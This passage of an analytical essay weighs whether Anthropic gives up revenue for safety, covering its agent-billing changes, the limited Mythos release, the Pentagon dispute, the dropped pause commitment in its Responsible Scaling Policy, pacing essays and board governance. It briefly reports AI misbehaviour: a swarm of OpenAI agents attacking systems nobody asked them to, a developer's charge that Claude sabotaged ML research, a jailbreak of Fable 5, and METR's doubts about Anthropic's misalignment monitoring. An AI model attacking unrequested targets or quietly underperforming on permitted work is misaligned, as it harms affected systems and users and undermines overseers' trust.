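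Anthropic then suspended the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to begin. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* suggests that Anthropic was worried about losing customers to a cheaper rival shortly before selling shares. This is a good guess, because Anthropic was still short of computing power and had given no safety reason for either decision.

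The rules have been confusing since then. In June Anthropic said that outside apps could still draw on subscription limits (Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*). But Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, found in July that an outside coding agent that accepted his Claude login still charged him separately for everything he used. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page forbids developers from running their products on their users' subscriptions.

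It is hard to see how any of this would spread safer practices. Anthropic didn't present the ban as a way to move people from a loosely supervised agent to Claude Code, with its classifier and prompts, though one could argue that it had that effect. Anyone willing to pay full price could keep running OpenClaw with no more safeguards than before. The ban also antagonized independent developers, who are among the people most likely to adopt a free sandbox.

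Anthropic had an unusually good chance to set a norm. By The Next Web's count, more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running, and many of their owners badly wanted cheap access to Claude. Anthropic could have offered limited cheap access to any outside agent that ran in a sandbox and asked before deleting things. This would have used no more computing power than the credit Anthropic announced in May, and it would have given developers a financial reason to adopt safeguards their users hadn't asked for.

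## What has Anthropic done when caution would cost it money?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it wouldn't release to the public. The model was very good at finding security flaws in software, which helps both the people who repair systems and the people who break into them. Anthropic gave it to a chosen group of organizations so that they could patch their software first. In early June the company released Fable 5 to the public, which Masnick describes as a model of the same class with extra guardrails. If a request to Fable 5 looks dangerous, an older model answers it instead.

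Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the two-month wait cost. The company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter, so if a general release would have raised sales by 10%, the delay cost about $770 million. The real figure could be much lower, because Anthropic was short of computing power that spring and may have struggled to serve the extra demand. In the same month, it cited limited capacity when it stopped subscribers from running outside agents on their plans.

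In June, Anthropic sold the version with guardrails to everybody but limited the new version of Mythos to companies it had vetted. The two models presumably need similar amounts of computing power, so the guardrails, rather than a shortage of computing power, seem to explain why Anthropic sold one more widely.

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as hyping its products as so good that they're bad. Masnick thinks the truth about Mythos probably lies somewhere between hype and proper caution, having heard from people in the industry that the model was useful but not magical.

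Anthropic also had reason to fear the government. In June the Trump administration put export controls on Fable 5 and the new Mythos, and Anthropic had to shut off access to both. The administration acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, told it about a jailbreak, meaning a way around the guardrails. A purely commercial company might have foreseen this kind of trouble in April and held the model back too.

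The limited release is still decent evidence that Anthropic will delay a product for safety. It also has some bearing on agents, because a model that can find and exploit flaws is most dangerous when it can act on what it finds, and Anthropic kept it from most of the programmers who pay for Claude Code. But how often Claude Code should ask permission is a different kind of decision. Few companies would ignore the risk of a model helping criminals break into banks, whereas a permission prompt is easy to drop because each one matters so little.

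### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic asked the US Defense Department to promise in writing that it wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department refused and threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a danger to national security. Anthropic kept its terms and lost a $200 million contract, according to *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

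Anthropic could easily afford to lose the $200 million contract, which was worth less than 1.5% of a year's sales at its February 2026 run-rate revenue of $14 billion. The threatened label was more serious because it could frighten away other customers, and the government did impose it. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). A court in California had earlier found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic listed the Pentagon among the risks it disclosed to investors (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

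Scarce computing power doesn't explain the refusal, since Anthropic was willing to keep the contract if the department accepted two limits. Fear of blame might explain part of it, because a company would be in serious trouble if its model chose the wrong target. Anthropic may also have expected its staff and some customers to admire it for standing firm.

Some of Anthropic's investors didn't see the refusal as an investment in the company's reputation. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), relaying reporting by The Information, says some complained that Amodei ignored even experienced technology executives when the company faced a major threat such as this one. Another investor said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

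Thompson (2026), a technology analyst, argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively, and even to challenge the government. On this view, the sacrifice was sincere, but it also helps people at Anthropic trust their own motives the next time they do something profitable. This explanation is subtler than greed, and it is a plausible account of how rationalization could work in a company full of conscientious people.

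The Pentagon dispute is probably the best evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put a principle ahead of money, because the company knew about the threat and still refused. It is weaker evidence about how Anthropic will handle agents. Keeping a person in charge of a weapon resembles keeping a person in charge of a coding agent, but in the dispute Anthropic needed one customer to agree to a contract term, while it can change Claude Code's defaults itself.

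### Customers Anthropic turns away

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, and it bars Chinese-owned companies even when they operate elsewhere. 虎嗅网's *不要恨达里奥，那会影响你的判断力* (2026), a hostile but partly admiring profile of Amodei, complains that the ban covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries and that individual users in China live in fear of losing their accounts. Amodei lists the policy among nine costly decisions.

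Several motives could explain the policy. Amodei seems sincere in wanting democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. But some of the companies the policy excludes build competing models and could learn a good deal from Claude's answers. The US government has also been tightening its controls on China's access to AI, so Anthropic may have given up sales that it expected to lose anyway. Whatever the motive, the policy determines who can buy Claude's agents and has no effect on how safely those agents work.

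The same profile describes a decision that went the other way. Anthropic had misgivings about taking investment from Gulf states, but it needed the capital to stay at the frontier. In a private memo to staff that leaked in 2025, Amodei admitted that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success, and Anthropic set that principle aside.

In November 2026, the developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude of sabotaging machine learning research, a kind of work that coding agents do. He built an add-on that sends such work to competitors' models. In *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replies that the company doesn't degrade answers while customers are using the model, but that it limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. One of these was kernel work,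 writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently.

Here Anthropic made its model worse at something programmers will pay for, and at least one of them took his business elsewhere. The safety reason is that AI could become dangerous very quickly if it is good at improving AI. But the people who most want this skill build AI models, and many of them compete with Anthropic. It would help to know whether Anthropic's own researchers work under the same limits. If they don't, the company has kept a valuable tool for itself, which might be the safest arrangement but also suits its business.

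### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. The policy had exceptions. From October 2024, for example, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Substack, points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors the same month. According to the essay, Anthropic replaced the commitment with safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding, regular reports on risk, and outside review in certain cases. It also recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

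Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". If Anthropic alone stopped, less careful companies would take the lead, and the world might be less safe as a result.

This could well be true. A company that pauses loses customers, researchers and influence, and its competitors don't have to pause with it. A promise to pause would then hurt the careful company and hardly slow anyone else down.

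The argument only compares Anthropic with its rivals, so it sets no limit on how dangerous a model can be. Suppose Anthropic thinks its next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's equivalent has a 2% chance. By this argument, Anthropic should go ahead, and it should still go ahead if the figures are 10% and 20%, or 40% and 50%. As long as Anthropic believes it is the more careful company, it can excuse almost any release this way. Memorandum, a newsletter, objects that every participant in every arms race has used the same logic.

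Memorandum also reports that the new policy would trigger a pause only if Anthropic led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. That would limit the argument somewhat, since a company in the lead can't say that somebody else is already ahead. But the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic could usually find a test on which a competitor scored higher.

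Kaplan's reason wasn't entirely new, because the 2024 exception was also about careless competitors. But Anthropic had competitors when it published the first RSP in September 2023, and it still made pausing the general rule. It is easy to promise a pause when the dangerous models are years away. By 2026 they were much closer, and so was the point at which keeping the promise would cost Anthropic money.

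The public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2023) makes the timing look worse. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic discussed a threshold for models that can do AI research. Under the old policy, crossing it would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". By the autumn, the company said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. It had clarified the definition in April, so we can't be sure that the old rules would have forced a pause, but they would have mattered much more in late 2026 than in 2023.

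In Anthropic's defense, it disclosed how close it was to the threshold and published a report on the risks of Opus 4.6 anyway. Later versions of the policy added some oversight. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the trustees who help govern the company, the power to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve its choice of reviewers. Anthropic also clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it should. But any company can do that, and the earlier commitment was meant to limit Anthropic's discretion over whether to pause.

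The RSP is about models, but its revision also affects the case for agents, because Anthropic's early-learning argument for computer use relied on the stricter safeguards the policy promised for later models. That argument is less reassuring if the company can decide, when the dangerous models arrive, that the safeguards only make sense if everybody adopts them.

### An outside check on the company's judgment

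Without a firm commitment to pause, much depends on how well Anthropic assesses its own risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined one such assessment in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong goals was low.

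METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do that much damage. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give Claude good values. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR also thought, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

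This agreement is uncomfortable. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve, and improving them is Anthropic's business. An honest company can also miss a danger that its tests can't find.

METR's verdict is better evidence of Anthropic's competence than of its motives, but Anthropic deserves some credit for making it possible. It showed METR material that the public couldn't see, and the criticism appeared six days before the company filed its prospectus, when most companies would want to avoid bad publicity. The finding about monitoring should especially worry people who use agents, since monitoring is how Anthropic would notice an agent doing something nobody had asked for.

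### Slowing down together

In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg noted that Anthropic made this conditional on its global peers agreeing and on someone being able to enforce the agreement.

Amodei made the case at length on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said it had become more urgent because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

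Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments, since competition law might otherwise forbid such an agreement. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for other companies, and has since begun working with such evaluators.

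The first step, letting evaluators in, is the cheapest because it doesn't delay a product, though evaluators can embarrass a company. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible policy design because companies are more likely to accept it, but it also means they give up little by endorsing it. Karpf reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX both responded favorably.

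Part of the essay is hard to reconcile with the revision of the RSP. Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time, but that researchers can learn so much from today's models that another year or two could greatly reduce the danger. So Anthropic had a commitment to pause during the years when he saw little use in slowing down, and dropped it less than seven months before he announced that slowing down had become essential. He could answer that the old commitment concerned Anthropic alone, while the essay is about everybody. But if extra time now helps safety research so much, a pause by one leading company should be more useful than before.

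Anthropic was even more cautious about acting alone in what it told investors in October. After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from using embedded evaluators, the company won't slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does. He also thinks the company played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. It may have done so to attract investors, few of whom want to hear that a company plans to delay its products. But companies can be sued over misleading statements in a prospectus, so they tend to word it carefully. If Anthropic had firmly decided to slow down alone, it would have had good reason to warn the people buying its shares.

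Amodei sounded much bolder on 19 November, the day the shares began trading. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and that people could still control them. He also said it wouldn't give in to pressure from business or politics, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Breaking the promise would be embarrassing but hard to prove, because Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough.

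Eleven days later, Amodei followed the promise with a concrete step. In a second essay on pacing, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

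The company had also paused general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and was moving more than 100 people, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers, into safety and security work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei calls the wait an experiment.

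Anthropic accepted these costs without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading companies are so close together. A purely commercial company would also want to protect its models from thieves, because they are its most valuable property, but it would probably try to do so without postponing training. The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice, though it could become larger if Anthropic extends the wait.

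Amodei conceded in the same essay that a race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that if this is true, Anthropic could be slower than it has been and the approach would still work to some extent.

The delay concerns the next generation of models more than it concerns agents. Anthropic kept selling Claude Code in the meantime. Its customers will wait longer for a better model, but the agents they already use work as before.

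### Who could make Anthropic keep its word?

Anthropic has some legal protection against the pressure to maximize profit. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. If the directors delay a model and the share price falls, they can point to this duty. But the duty doesn't specify how much weight to give each consideration, so they could also release the model and say they had considered everybody's interests.

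The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have more effect, because it chooses most of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how the company has divided votes among several kinds of shares.

| Shares | Who holds them | What they can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | The LTBT | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
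| Class F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| Class A | Public investors, among others | General matters, with one vote per share |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

The trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three. Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders on general matters as long as the founders vote together. A dissatisfied pension fund could therefore sell its shares but not replace the board.

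However, the founders and shareholders can dissolve the trust. According to NPR, this requires all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders to approve. Any one founder can therefore block it, and investors can't do it alone. The danger is that founders and employees who disliked a decision could combine to remove the people responsible for it.

Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, described to NPR a case in which the company has built a very advanced model and must decide whether to release it or test it for another couple of months. If the trust's side wants to wait, he says, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". They might never have to hold a vote, since trustees who know they can lose their power have a reason to avoid a conflict.

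Tallarita also expects the share price to influence these decisions. If Anthropic puts safety ahead of profits, the price will react, and investors will have reasons to press the company to change course. The founders' votes protect them from being removed, but each of the seven holds shares worth more than $20 billion and would lose money if the price fell.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of nearly $44 million each, though early employees surely have far more than recent ones. If a safety delay cut the share price by 10%, they would lose about $23 billion in total, or $4.4 million each on average. Employees who weren't founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price.

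Many of these people joined because they were worried about AI, and some of them would gladly lose a few million dollars to prevent a disaster. But they will usually have to choose between a small, uncertain improvement in safety and a price fall that they can see on their phones. People with $44 million at stake are likely to find the arguments for releasing the model a little more convincing. On the other hand, another million may not matter much to people that rich, so Anthropic's employees might resist the pressure better than Tallarita fears.

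The prospectus says the LTBT's trustees have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trust also has only indirect influence over the decisions that shape Claude Code. It might step in if Anthropic tried to release a catastrophic model, but it elects directors, and directors of a trillion-dollar company seldom discuss whether a coding agent's sandbox should be on by default. Product teams make most of those choices, and many of their members own shares.
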